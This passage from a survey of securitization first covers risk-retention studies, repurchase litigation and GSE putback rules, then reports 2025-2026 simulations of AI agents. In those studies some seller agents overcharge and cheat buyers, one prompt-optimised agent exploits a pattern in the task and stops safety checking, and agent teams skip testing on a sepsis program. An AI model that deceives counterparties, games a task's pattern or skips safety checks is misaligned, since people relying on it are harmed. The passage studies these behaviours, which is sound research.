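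Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, used the same method on 63,153 loans that sponsors securitized between 2010 and 2019. They also found that loans became smaller relative to the property's value and income, but they found significantly lower interest rates after the rule. The rule could move rates either way, since safer loans deserve lower rates but the cost of holding the retained piece pushes rates up. The longer period may also matter. Private commercial lending was still recovering from the crisis in 2010, and if the gap between private and agency rates was already narrowing, the lower rates found after the rule could reflect that trend instead.

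*Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024), by Agarwal and colleagues, reports that the risk retention rule slowed credit growth at banks. Agarwal and colleagues also found that loans were less likely to default, and that sponsors took longer to securitize them and did less rating shopping, which means approaching several rating agencies and using the most favourable opinions. The evidence that the rule made commercial lending more conservative is therefore fairly good, but its cost to borrowers is unsettled. The rule may have reduced the credit available to them instead of raising their rates.

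Furfine tested whether the rule affected loan quality in ways that the recorded facts about each loan didn't capture. Using each loan's status in June 2018, he estimated that private loans made under the rule were nearly 5 percentage points less likely to be in trouble than similar loans. However, only 2,871 of the 62,155 loans counted as troubled. About 80 percent of these were still up to date with their payments and counted only because the company collecting them had put them on a watchlist. That leaves fewer than 600 loans with more serious problems, after at most eighteen months under the rule. Furfine called this evidence preliminary, and it is only weak evidence about actual losses. The published journal version, Furfine (2020), reaches the same main conclusions.

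He also showed that the rule changed how much risk first-loss holders took on. In 234 private deals from 2004 to 2007, the B-piece averaged 3.4 percent of the deal's face value. In the 24 deals in his sample that used only horizontal retention after the rule, it averaged 10.3 percent. Lenders hurried to securitize loans before the requirement took effect. By the deadline, the median time between making and securitizing a private loan had fallen from 3.5 months in early 2016 to just over two months, while the exempt loans showed no such change.

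The size of the larger B-pieces also revealed less about the risk of the loans. Before the crisis, most B-pieces were between 1.5 and 5 percent of the deal, and they were larger when the loans looked riskier. After the rule, nearly all were between 10.0 and 10.6 percent, whatever was in the pool. Guo and Wu had predicted that compulsory shares would cause this loss of signaling.

### When sponsors sell the piece the rule makes them keep

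Sponsors could choose the form of retention. In Furfine's sample, 23 deals had vertical shares, 24 had horizontal ones and 16 combined them. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2020) found that when a sponsor kept the most junior tranches, investors accepted lower yields on the deal's investment-grade bonds, relative to market rates. They interpreted the choice as a signal of good loans. A first-loss piece is a bad investment if the loans are poor, so a sponsor that knows they are poor should prefer a vertical share.

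The argument works only if the sponsor keeps the piece, and in commercial deals the sponsor usually sells it to a B-piece buyer. Furfine and Zborowski (2026), in *Selling Risk Retention Bonds Signals Low Quality Collateral*, argue that horizontal retention should then signal worse loans, because a sponsor with good loans would want to keep part of them and one with poor loans would prefer someone else to take the first losses. They found that deals with horizontal retention were less profitable overall and that their loans later performed worse. They also report that the earlier finding about yields disappears after changes to the method that they consider reasonable.

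Suppose a sponsor expects losses of 2 percent on one pool and 6 percent on another, and buyers can't tell the pools apart. If the sponsor has to hold the first-loss piece itself, choosing that form of retention for the worse pool is expensive. If it can sell the piece at a price based on the average pool, it gains by selling the piece from the worse pool and keeping a vertical share of the better one. Once the sponsor can sell the first-loss piece, choosing that form therefore suggests a worse pool rather than a better one.

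B-piece buyers complicate this because they are specialists who examine the loans before they buy. A buyer that has to hold the piece for five years should pay less for a bad pool or refuse it, and having a careful specialist involved might reassure other investors. Furfine and Zborowski's results on loan performance suggest that this protection was incomplete. But sponsors chose the form of retention themselves, so the results don't show whether horizontal retention made the loans worse or sponsors with worse loans preferred it. In his earlier study, Furfine found no clear difference in loan terms between the three forms when he included all property types.

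If Furfine and Zborowski are right, sponsors have less at risk than the threefold increase in the size of the B-piece suggests. A sponsor that sells the piece remains responsible for the buyer's compliance but keeps none of the credit risk. The rule then depends on the outside buyer to put pressure on the sponsor, much as B-piece buyers did, or failed to do, before the crisis.

### What the exemptions leave untested

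The crisis began with home loans, but nearly all of this evidence comes from commercial mortgages. The American rule exempts home loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as well as private pools that contain only qualified mortgages. The remaining private pools contain at least some unusual loans, so comparing them with exempt pools would mix the effect of retention with differences between types of borrower.

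Since 2014, another part of Dodd-Frank had also required lenders to check that borrowers could repay these loans. DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2017) estimated that this ability-to-repay rule raised interest rates on large home loans by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points and eliminated about 15 percent of the affected market. A study of home loans that didn't account for this rule could mistake its effects for those of retention.

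Cheng studied American banks that securitized home loans. After the rule took effect for them in December 2015, their share of overdue loans fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Their risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily, rose by 2 percentage points relative to total assets. Cheng concluded that the banks had monitored borrowers more carefully but had also moved into riskier assets. In his model, banks do both only when the share of risk they must keep is too high, so he argued that 5 percent is too much.

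The conclusion depends heavily on the model. Retained first-loss pieces can require more capital, so the measure might rise even if a bank had not chosen riskier loans. Many of the home loans that banks securitize are exempt, and the study uses results for whole banks, so it can't show that the loans a bank had to keep a share of were the ones that improved. A fall of 0.3 points in overdue loans is encouraging but small compared with the default rates of 2006.

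The results for commercial mortgages may not transfer to home loans either. The median private loan in Furfine's data was about $8.4 million, and a B-piece buyer can study the tenants and leases behind a loan of that size. The New Century pool had thousands of much smaller loans, and examining each one would cost an outside buyer far more. Borrowers rarely repay commercial mortgages early, but many subprime borrowers refinanced within a few years, which could hide poor screening while house prices rose.

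These studies also cover no severe downturn. Furfine's loan records end in June 2018 and Sah and Singh's sample in 2019. If first-loss pieces are the "fair weather" device that Fender and Mitchell described, the commercial evidence could look favourable even if the rule would do little for lending before another crash. European home loans would test more directly what the American rule left out, since European sellers have no exemption for safe mortgages.

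American regulators may still change how risk-retention rules treat home loans. The July 2026 federal regulatory agenda kept a risk-retention item, listed under the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, that seems to concern residential assets. *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026), from CREFC, a trade association for commercial property finance, reports that the item had been there since October 2025 but gives no details of the change. It also notes that most of the new items on the agenda would loosen or remove existing rules.

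## Repurchase claims and court cases

Before 2008, investors relied on the seller's duty to buy back loans that breached the seller's contractual promises, called representations and warranties. A demand for such a buyback is called a putback. In principle, this duty made a lender pay for careless work without tying up capital in every loan it sold. According to McCoy and Wachter's *Representations and Warranties*, rating agencies advertised their reviews of the promises in each private deal as a reason to trust their ratings.

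### What a seller promised

A typical sale contract contained more than 50 representations and warranties. In them, the seller stated that the information about each loan was correct, that no borrower had been 30 days late in the past year, that the loans met agreed limits on credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, and that the borrowers lived in the houses. In contracts from before the crisis, the seller was in breach if a statement was false and the error materially reduced the loan's value or harmed the buyer's interest, even if the seller did not know about the error and could not have discovered it.

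These promises protected buyers better against false records than against missing soft information. In the case of the applicant whose overtime will end by Christmas, a lender that recorded the overtime as regular pay has given false information, but one that never phoned the employer may have broken no promise, unless the agreed lending standards required the call. Many sellers also stated that they knew of nothing likely to make a loan go delinquent. A lender that phoned, learned that the overtime was ending and made the loan anyway would break that promise, but one that never phoned would not. Sellers usually promised that nobody had been negligent, which might cover the failure to phone, but negligence is harder to prove than a wrong figure.

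In private securitizations, each company in the chain often made similar promises to the next, so a claim could pass back along the chain. Suppose a file omits the borrower's second mortgage, the borrower defaults on a $200,000 loan, and the sale of the house would leave a loss of $80,000. If the sponsor buys the loan back at the full price, it takes the $80,000 loss instead of the trust. The sponsor can then demand that the lender buy the loan back, and the lender might have a claim against the broker. If the lender is bankrupt, the sponsor bears the loss.

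In the trust of 100 loans described earlier, 20 defaults cost $1.6 million. If eight of the defaulted loans breached the contract and the sponsor bought them back, the loss would fall to $960,000. The mezzanine investors would lose $560,000 instead of $1.2 million. The first-loss investors would still lose everything, and the senior investors would lose nothing in either case. So only the mezzanine investors, who own 18 percent of the bonds by face value, would have a reason to pursue the claim.

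### A claim against Deutsche Bank

The New York Court of Appeals' *ACE Securities Corp. v DB Structured Products, Inc* (2015) describes one claim from start to finish. DB Structured Products, a Deutsche Bank company, bought 8,815 mortgages from at least three lenders and sold them to a trust through an affiliate. The deal closed on March 28, 2006, and the trust issued $500 million of certificates, with HSBC as trustee. Defaults later cost the trust and its investors almost $330 million.

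The trust had the right to examine every loan file and reject loans that didn't match the promises, but the contract relieved it and the investors of any duty to check. HSBC had to notify Deutsche Bank promptly if it learned of a breach. Deutsche Bank then had 60 days to correct the problem and 90 days, counted from the same notice, to buy back the loan. Investors could take certain steps themselves only if they held at least 25 percent of the voting rights and HSBC had failed to act within 15 days of a written request.

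Two investment funds that together held 25 percent hired a firm to examine some of the loans. The firm reported at least one broken promise about the borrower's income, debts or occupancy of the house in 99 percent of them. On January 12, 2012, the funds asked HSBC to demand that Deutsche Bank buy back the whole pool. They also urged HSBC to get a tolling agreement, in which the other side agrees to pause a legal deadline. HSBC did not get one and had not sued by March 28, when the funds sued on the trust's behalf for $250 million. HSBC took over the case in September.

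New York allows six years to sue for breach of contract, so the funds filed on the last possible day if the six years began when the deal closed. But Deutsche Bank's 90 days had not expired. For them to expire by March 28, HSBC would have had to give notice by about December 29, 2011, two weeks before the funds wrote their letter.

The trust argued that the time limit for suing began only when Deutsche Bank refused to buy back the loans. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the deal was structured to put the risk of bad loans on Deutsche Bank. The Court of Appeals disagreed. Deutsche Bank's statements were about the loans' condition on the closing date, so any false statement was a breach on that day. Buying back a loan was the remedy for that breach, not a separate promise about the future. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a roofing company had guaranteed repairs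 for twenty years. Because the company had promised a future service, each failure to repair was a new breach.

The court acknowledged that its approach to deadlines could be "harsh and manifestly unfair" to someone who did not know about the breach, but it preferred a date that everyone could identify in advance. Sellers can also fairly object to unlimited liability, because a borrower might default after 15 years for reasons unrelated to the original file. However, rising house prices can hide a false file for years while the time limit for suing keeps running. The trust lost on the deadline alone, so no court decided whether 99 percent of the loans were defective.

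When the court ruled in June 2015, six years had already passed for every deal that closed before June 2009, including nearly all the subprime securitizations of the boom. The only claims left on those deals under New York law were ones that investors had already filed or protected with tolling agreements. In *Deutsche Bank v. Flagstar* (2018), the same court refused to enforce a clause that would have started the six-year period later. A National Law Review article on that ruling argued that the same starting date should apply when a buyer asks for indemnity instead of repurchase.

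### Proving that a loan was bad

A repurchase claim is easiest to prove when the borrower missed one of the first three payments, because payment records normally show it. To prove that an appraisal was too high, someone has to work out what the house was worth years earlier. Lenders made exceptions to their standards for applicants with other strengths, and McCoy and Wachter describe disputes over those exceptions as particularly messy. The buyer often lacks the documents it needs.

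Sampling makes the proof much cheaper. Suppose 4,000 loans in a group of trusts have defaulted, losing $80,000 each, or $320 million in total, and a full review costs $1,000 per file. Reviewing every file would cost $4 million, while reviewing 400 chosen at random would cost $400,000. If 60 percent of the sampled loans breached the contract, the share among all 4,000 would very probably be between 55 and 65 percent, which would make the claim worth between $176 million and $208 million.

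A sample shows how common errors are, but sellers can still dispute how much each one mattered, such as a file that wrongly describes a contractor as self-employed. McCoy and Wachter note that buyers tend to ignore such errors until a loan defaults, then cite them even if falling house prices caused most of the loss.

Judges accepted sampling in some cases. In *Assured Guaranty v. Flagstar*, an insurer of mortgage bonds relied on a sample of 800 loans, and its expert found serious defects in about three-quarters of them. A federal judge awarded the insurer about $90 million in 2013. He held that the insurer had to show that the defects had materially increased its risk of loss, but not that they had caused the defaults.

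A trustee that relies on sampling must still give the seller notice. In *U.S. Bank v. DLJ Mortgage Capital* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals held that a trustee had to identify each loan to the seller before suing over it. A trustee can't identify loans that nobody has examined, so this requirement removes much of the saving from sampling. The funds in the ACE case had tried to return the entire pool after reviewing only part of it.

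### Why claims stopped partway up the chain

The lenders at the start of the chain often had no money left to pay for putbacks. More than 100 thinly capitalized nonbank lenders collapsed after losing their funding in 2007. For example, if a lender with $10 million of capital made 5,000 loans of $200,000 in a year and each putback cost it $80,000, its capital would cover 125 putbacks, or 2.5 percent of the year's loans. McCoy and Wachter cite the bankruptcy examiner's report on New Century as evidence that putbacks also helped ruin some lenders.

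Sponsors such as Deutsche Bank could still pay, but a claim against one usually had to go through the trustee, which earned the same fee whether or not it pursued claims. HSBC, as trustee, had to give notice of a breach only once it learned of one, so looking for breaches could only bring it work and disputes. Investors could sue a trustee for neglect, but in a 2014 case against Bank of New York Mellon, a federal appeals court held that they would have to show defects loan by loan and trust by trust.

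The 25 percent requirement protected trustees and sellers from many small suits, but it could also prevent the investors with the most to gain from acting. In the 100-loan example, the mezzanine investors would have only 18 percent of the votes if votes followed face value, so they would need support from senior investors, who would have no losses to recover. McCoy and Wachter note that some groups of investors did reach the threshold, but their members had to find each other first, and each would share the benefit with investors who had paid none of the costs.

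Most contracts also made repurchase the only remedy, which prevented investors from cancelling a deal even if almost every loan in it was bad. In a 2017 case against Nomura, a trustee tried to avoid this limit by relying on a broader promise that the deal documents contained no untrue statements. The New York Court of Appeals held that the limit still applied, because the disputed statements were about individual loans.

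### What the claims recovered

Large investors did better when they negotiated as a group. In 2011, Bank of America agreed to pay $8.5 billion to settle claims over 530 trusts created by Countrywide, which it had bought in 2008. The settlement came to 2 percent of the roughly $424 billion of loans the trusts had originally held. If those loans lost 20 percent of their value, investors recovered a tenth of their losses. The trust in the ACE case lost nearly two-thirds of the face value of its certificates, although it was probably far worse than average.

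Insurers that had guaranteed mortgage bonds could sue without a trustee or a vote of investors, because sellers had made promises directly to them. They recovered large amounts, but New York's highest court limited their claims too. In *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2018), it held that an insurer suing over bad loans could only demand that the seller repurchase them, and that an insurer claiming fraud had to show it had reasonably relied on the seller's statements. Ambac settled with Countrywide's owner, Bank of America, in 2022.

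The main recoveries were as follows. McCoy and Wachter report the first two amounts, and the others are settlements that the parties announced.

| Who recovered the money | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, on loans they had bought | More than 3,000 companies | $76.1 billion |
| Regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, on private bonds they had bought | 16 financial institutions | $18.2 billion |
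| 530 Countrywide trusts | Bank of America | $8.5 billion |
| 330 JPMorgan trusts | JPMorgan Chase | $4.5 billion |
| Ambac, an insurer | Bank of America | $1.8 billion |
| MBIA, an insurer | Bank of America | $1.7 billion |

The amounts are not directly comparable. A company that buys back a loan may recover part of the price from the borrower or the house, whereas a company that pays a cash settlement gets nothing back. The second row also comes from lawsuits under securities law, which concerned what sellers had told investors and did not depend on the repurchase clauses.

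The federal government had stronger penalties for loans it insured through the Federal Housing Administration. A lender that knowingly submitted a defective loan for insurance could owe three times the government's loss, plus $5,000 to $11,000 per claim. The government recovered more than $5 billion in these and other housing and mortgage fraud cases between January 2009 and October 2015. Private deals were harder to treat as fraud. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled on loans that Countrywide had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It held that deliberately breaking a contractual promise about loan quality was fraud only if the seller had intended to deceive the buyer when it made the promise.

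### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recovered far more than private investors, even though their loans performed better on average. Their standard contracts contained stronger promises, and they brought claims themselves instead of relying on trustees. They could also stop buying from a lender that refused to pay, and many lenders would have lost most of their business if that happened.

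From January 2009 to September 2015, the two companies withdrew or stopped pursuing $61.9 billion of their repurchase demands, so they collected on about 55 percent of the combined total. The average payment on settled claims was also well below the price of the loans. McCoy and Wachter cite incomplete evidence that the companies demanded repurchase of less than 2 percent of the balance of standard 30-year loans with full paperwork.

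In response, many lenders set minimum credit scores above those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required, and some large banks withdrew from government-insured lending. McCoy and Wachter cite a 2014 study by Hartman-Glaser and others that linked tighter lending standards to changes in the probability of a repurchase request. They also cite an estimate that lenders would have made 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 under 2001 standards. That estimate covers every cause of tighter credit, including new regulations and banks' recent losses, so repurchase requests account for only part of it.

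In 2014, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac revised their repurchase rules because lenders' fear of repurchases was limiting credit, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *New Fannie, Freddie Rep & Warrant Framework Favorably Received* reported. Under the current version, in Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025), a lender is generally safe from claims over its assessment of the borrower and the property once the borrower has made 36 monthly payments, with no more than two 30 days late and none 60 days late. This applies to loans acquired since July 2014. Neither the lender nor the broker may make any of these payments for the borrower. A lender can get this protection earlier if Fannie Mae reviews the complete file and accepts the loan.

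The lender remains liable for the life of the loan for false statements, omissions, inaccurate data, defects in legal title and violations of the law, so the time limit mainly protects lenders that made honest mistakes of judgement. The limit might have cost buyers little on the worst loans of the boom, since a third of the subprime loans made in 2006 defaulted within two years. It would have protected more lenders on loans made in 2002 or 2003, when rising house prices gave weak borrowers time to reach 36 payments.

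Lenders faced another wave of claims after the pandemic refinancing boom. The share of loans with serious defects peaked in the third quarter of 2022 and repurchase requests peaked in early 2023, according to Freddie Mac's *Building Upon Our Progress to Improve Loan Quality*. Many of these loans were performing, meaning that the borrowers were paying on time, but Freddie Mac treated repurchase as its main remedy for defective loans either way. A lender could therefore have to buy back a performing low-interest loan just after market rates had risen, when the loan was worth much less than its balance.

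Freddie Mac replaced most of these repurchases with a fee, first for a few lenders and then, from the first quarter of 2025, for any lender that chose to join. The *Performing Loan (PL) Repurchase Alternative Pilot FAQ* explains that staff examine a sample of each lender's loans and estimate its defect rate for the quarter. A lender with a rate below 2 percent pays nothing. Above that, the fee is a percentage of all the loans the lender sold that quarter, so a fee of 0.05 percent on $400 million of loans would be $200,000. If a defective loan later goes delinquent during the 36-month period, the lender must buy it back immediately.

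This arrangement avoids several of the problems that defeated private investors. Both sides agree in advance to rely on a sample, and the lender pays soon after making the loans. The fee also doesn't depend on house prices, so a lender can owe it during a boom, when a putback is worth little to a buyer. But a lender has no reason to reduce its defect rate below 2 percent, apart from the risk of having to buy back loans that go delinquent. Lenders too small for a reliable sample pay no fee.

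Repurchases have since fallen sharply. Freddie Mac (2026) reports that repurchases of performing loans were 47 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though its new business had grown from $94 billion to $110 billion. The drop doesn't show that lending improved by as much, because the figures leave out loans for which lenders paid a fee instead. Fannie Mae has also eased its rules. According to MBA Newslink's *Advocacy Update* (2025), lenders can now get relief when a borrower concealed debts other than mortgages, if Fannie Mae's software approved the loan and certain other conditions are met.

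### Did the threat of claims make lenders careful?

The threat of putbacks did not prevent the decline in lending standards before 2007. McCoy and Wachter point out that lenders competing for business broke even simple promises, such as limits on loan-to-value ratios. They also argue that the promises may have made matters worse by persuading investors that they didn't need to check the loans themselves.

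In the earlier yes-or-no example, checking was profitable only if the lender expected to take back at least one bad loan in ten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of bad loans contain a provable breach, investors and trustees pursue 40 percent of those in time, and the lender is still solvent in 40 percent of those cases. The lender can then expect to take back only 9.6 percent of its bad loans, which is below the threshold. If claims settle for half their value, its expected cost falls to the equivalent of taking back 4.8 percent. Several moderate obstacles can therefore combine to remove the incentive to check.

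Lenders became more careful when they expected to pay for bad loans soon. A director at the rating agency Fitch said that lenders were tightening their standards to avoid repurchase requests over early defaults, according to National Mortgage News' *Fitch Loan Repo Rise Not a Trend*. Lenders' caution after 2009 is further evidence, though by then they had also seen the effects of falling house prices. Putbacks therefore seem able to deter careless lending if claims come quickly and the lender can afford to pay them. Most claims on private securitizations came years later, often against a different company from the one that made the loans, as when Bank of America paid for Countrywide's lending. Those payments mainly moved losses from investors and insurers to the shareholders of banks that had survived.

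Scholars disagree about whether better contracts would be enough. Zuckerman (2014) argues in the law journal note *Securitization Reform* that improving representations and warranties is the most promising reform, because the main problem was that the parties couldn't tell who would finally bear the risk. McCoy and Wachter think clearer contracts would not deter lenders unless there was money to pay repurchase claims. They want lenders to build up reserves for these claims during booms and to meet stricter capital standards. Banks had based these reserves on past losses, so they set aside the least while making the worst loans.

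Such a rule would have to cover independent mortgage companies. They took over much of the market from banks after the crisis, partly because they had no old claims to pay and little capital to lose in new ones. When McCoy and Wachter were writing, federal bank regulators had no authority to set capital requirements for these companies, and there was no evidence that investors paid less for loans from weakly capitalized sellers. If only some lenders had to hold reserves, the others could offer cheaper loans and gain market share, and they would be the most likely to fail to keep their repurchase promises in the next downturn.

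## Experiments with AI agents that trade and delegate, and the systems now in use

Economists studied screening through loan records that lenders, investors and credit bureaus had kept for other reasons. The evidence on whether AI agents check what they accept comes mostly from simulations that researchers built in 2025 and 2026. The researchers control each agent's information and rewards, so they can separate causes that occurred together in the mortgage market. But the agents earn points or pretend dollars, and no company loses money when one is careless.

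### Buying from the first business that answers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, up to 300 of them for 100 customers. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The search returned only names and descriptions, so the agent had to ask a business about details such as outdoor seating.

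Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music. In the experiment, a complete match was worth twice the average price, or $22, and anything less was worth nothing. If the agent finds a match for $10, the customer gains $12. If it pays $10 without asking about the music and there is none, the customer loses $10.

Asking helped the models choose a restaurant. With an ordinary search, most of the commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored everything else. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

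When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better.

Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the type of business. The most evenly spread result came from GPT-4.1, which took the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third's 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These figures show how little the agents compared offers, but they don't measure how much money customers lost as a result.

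Some restaurants made false claims, such as awards they had not won or reviews that nobody had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the claims. GPT-4o and two small open models paid noticeably more to the restaurants that lied. The market gave agents no way to look up an award, so even the best models could only ignore the claim. An agent that ignores every credential protects its customer from liars, but it also gives honest businesses no reason to earn credentials. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

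### Sellers who know more than their buyers

In some markets, such as car repair, the buyer may never find out whether an expensive service was necessary. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems. A full repair cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

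With no rules, a seller could do the cheap repair and charge for the full one. Sellers always intended to do this when their instructions gave them no goal or told them to maximize their own earnings. In a single round, no buyer approached them. Under a second set of rules, buyers could see which repair they had received, and the seller had to charge the price of that repair.

| Sellers' instructions | Average price, cheap repair | Average price, full repair | Seller's profit on each | Buyers who bought |
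|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 4 | 7 | 2 and 1 | All |
| Maximize own earnings | 5 | 9 | 3 and 3 | None |

Sellers in the first row earned more from the cheap repair, so buyers should have expected it every time. That repair would cost 4 and fix the problem half of the time, for an average gain of 1, which is less than the 1.6 from staying out. Sellers in the second row earned the same from either repair, so they had no reason to cheat, and an honest seller would have left the buyer 3 better off on average. The buyers apparently looked at the prices but not at the incentives those prices gave sellers. Avoiding the second group turned out to be lucky, because those sellers often intended to cheat anyway.

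A third rule obliged sellers to fix the problem. All buyers then took part, although sellers still overcharged them. Erlei and Meub call this rule liability, but it differs from the duty to buy back bad loans because the simulation made it impossible for sellers to leave a large problem unsolved. Buyers therefore never had to discover a breach, prove it and collect from a seller that might be bankrupt.

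Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers entered the market, but sellers with no stated goal or a selfish one kept cheating. Letting buyers recognize individual sellers raised the four buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were selfish. The buyers would have earned $102 in total by staying out for all 16 rounds. Sellers became mostly honest only when their instructions told them to care about fairness or about the buyer's earnings as well as their own. These results come from one model in one game, but they suggest that buyers' agents may not punish a dishonest seller even when they can identify it.

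### How an agent's share of the benefit affects its checking

The lending models predict that a party checks only if its own share of the benefit covers the cost. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this prediction directly, using a game based on Holmström's work on teams. An agent can answer an easy question and earn 0.35. Alternatively, it can give that up and pay a fee to find out which option in a partner's case is secretly unsafe. If it passes on a warning, the partner avoids the unsafe option and the team earns 1. The agent receives a share of that 1, so it gains by checking only if

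share ≥ 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs at least 45 percent of the team's reward. Checking is worth 1 to the team and costs 0.45, so the team would always want it.

Malenfant first scripted the partner's behaviour so that the check always benefited the team, then varied the share and the fee. Three models switched close to the predicted point.

| Share of the reward | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
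|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points too small | 0% checked | 15% | 0% |
| Exactly break-even | 69% | 100% | 3% |
| 5 points more than needed | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |

Two others did not. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 checked more often when its share was larger, but still checked more than half of the time when its share was small. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of the cases where doing so reduced its own reward. Opus 4.8 did so in 46 percent of such cases, mostly those further from the break-even point than the table covers. All five models could identify which choice earned them a larger reward, so arithmetic mistakes don't explain the checking. Opus and Fable sometimes mentioned protecting the partner among their reasons.

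Fable was no longer careful in a more realistic version of the game, in which a second copy of the model played the partner and made its own choices. Fable checked 56 percent of the time when checking was free and 6 percent when the fee was 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 99 percent of the time at that fee, but only 4 percent at a fee of 0.40. A model's willingness to check at its own expense in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will do so in another.

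In the game's standard version, the option that looked most valuable was always unsafe. Malenfant used software that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, and Muse's team success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent while its rate of checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new instructions contained the pattern, so the agents no longer needed to check. When Malenfant made safety unrelated to apparent value, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the least valuable option was unsafe, it fell to zero. Someone judging the agents by their results would not have noticed the problem until the pattern changed, much as models of mortgage default fitted to early subprime loans looked sound until 2005.

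Of the experiments described here, the game comes closest to varying who bears the loss, but it varies the checker's share of a gain. The checker loses nothing later if its check was poor, and the points do not belong to a company that could run out of money.

### Checking in teams

Agents can also neglect checks when they gain nothing by skipping them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

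These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. There were 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, and the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second job, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model that is careful when working alone is therefore not reliably careful in a team, and a model with a small gap on one job may have a large one on another.

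Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed its failures less often, and were less likely to fix the failures they noticed. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows the gain that remains after removing the part those three behaviours account for.

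| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | After allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one programmer whose instructions made it responsible for the whole program and let it change anyone's work. The document seems to have helped by making each programmer more cautious within its own part. Peer review did not consistently bring the teams back to the level of a single agent in any version that Srinivasan and colleagues tried. They gave each programmer its own reviewer, had programmers review each other, and had the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

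The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. A language model read the transcripts and recorded who had tested what, but it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement. On the news job, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also used only Anthropic's models, and all the agents in a team worked for the same owner.

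*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) reports a small but more direct test of whether an automated software checker is less strict when other checkers are present. A scanning agent blocked 41 percent of bad changes when it worked alone and 30 percent when it was one of several checkers. With about 60 trials of each kind, a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, looked for a similar effect in a six-step supply chain, from raw materials to a shop. One agent handled each step and could flag problems in the records it received. Arslan planted an error at one of the first five steps and compared the results with otherwise identical chains that had no error. Arslan told some agents that they were personally responsible for flagging problems and others that everyone shared the duty. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies.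 Arslan preregistered the prediction that shared responsibility would do more harm when more companies were involved, but this did not happen with either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Personal responsibility did make agents better at telling faulty chains from sound ones, by about 4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 6 for Haiku, whatever the number of companies. Arslan had not planned this comparison, and the result for GPT-4.1 mini depended on the most emphatic of three wordings. Every chain had six steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking gets worse as chains get longer.

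### Auditors that repeat what they read

Arslan then gave an auditing agent the six reports from each faulty chain and asked it which step had introduced the error. Each report that flagged a problem contained the reporting agent's observations and a line naming the step that agent suspected. In a second version of the test, Arslan deleted only that line. In a third, the auditor read the original documents instead of the reports. The table shows how often the auditor found the right step.

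| What the auditor read | GPT-4.1 mini chain, no agent suspected the right step | GPT-4.1 mini chain, some agent did | Haiku chain, no agent suspected the right step | Haiku chain, some agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4% | 71% | 9% | 81% |
| Reports without the suspicion | 45% | 56% | 35% | 72% |
| Original documents | 60% | 77% | 69% | 69% |

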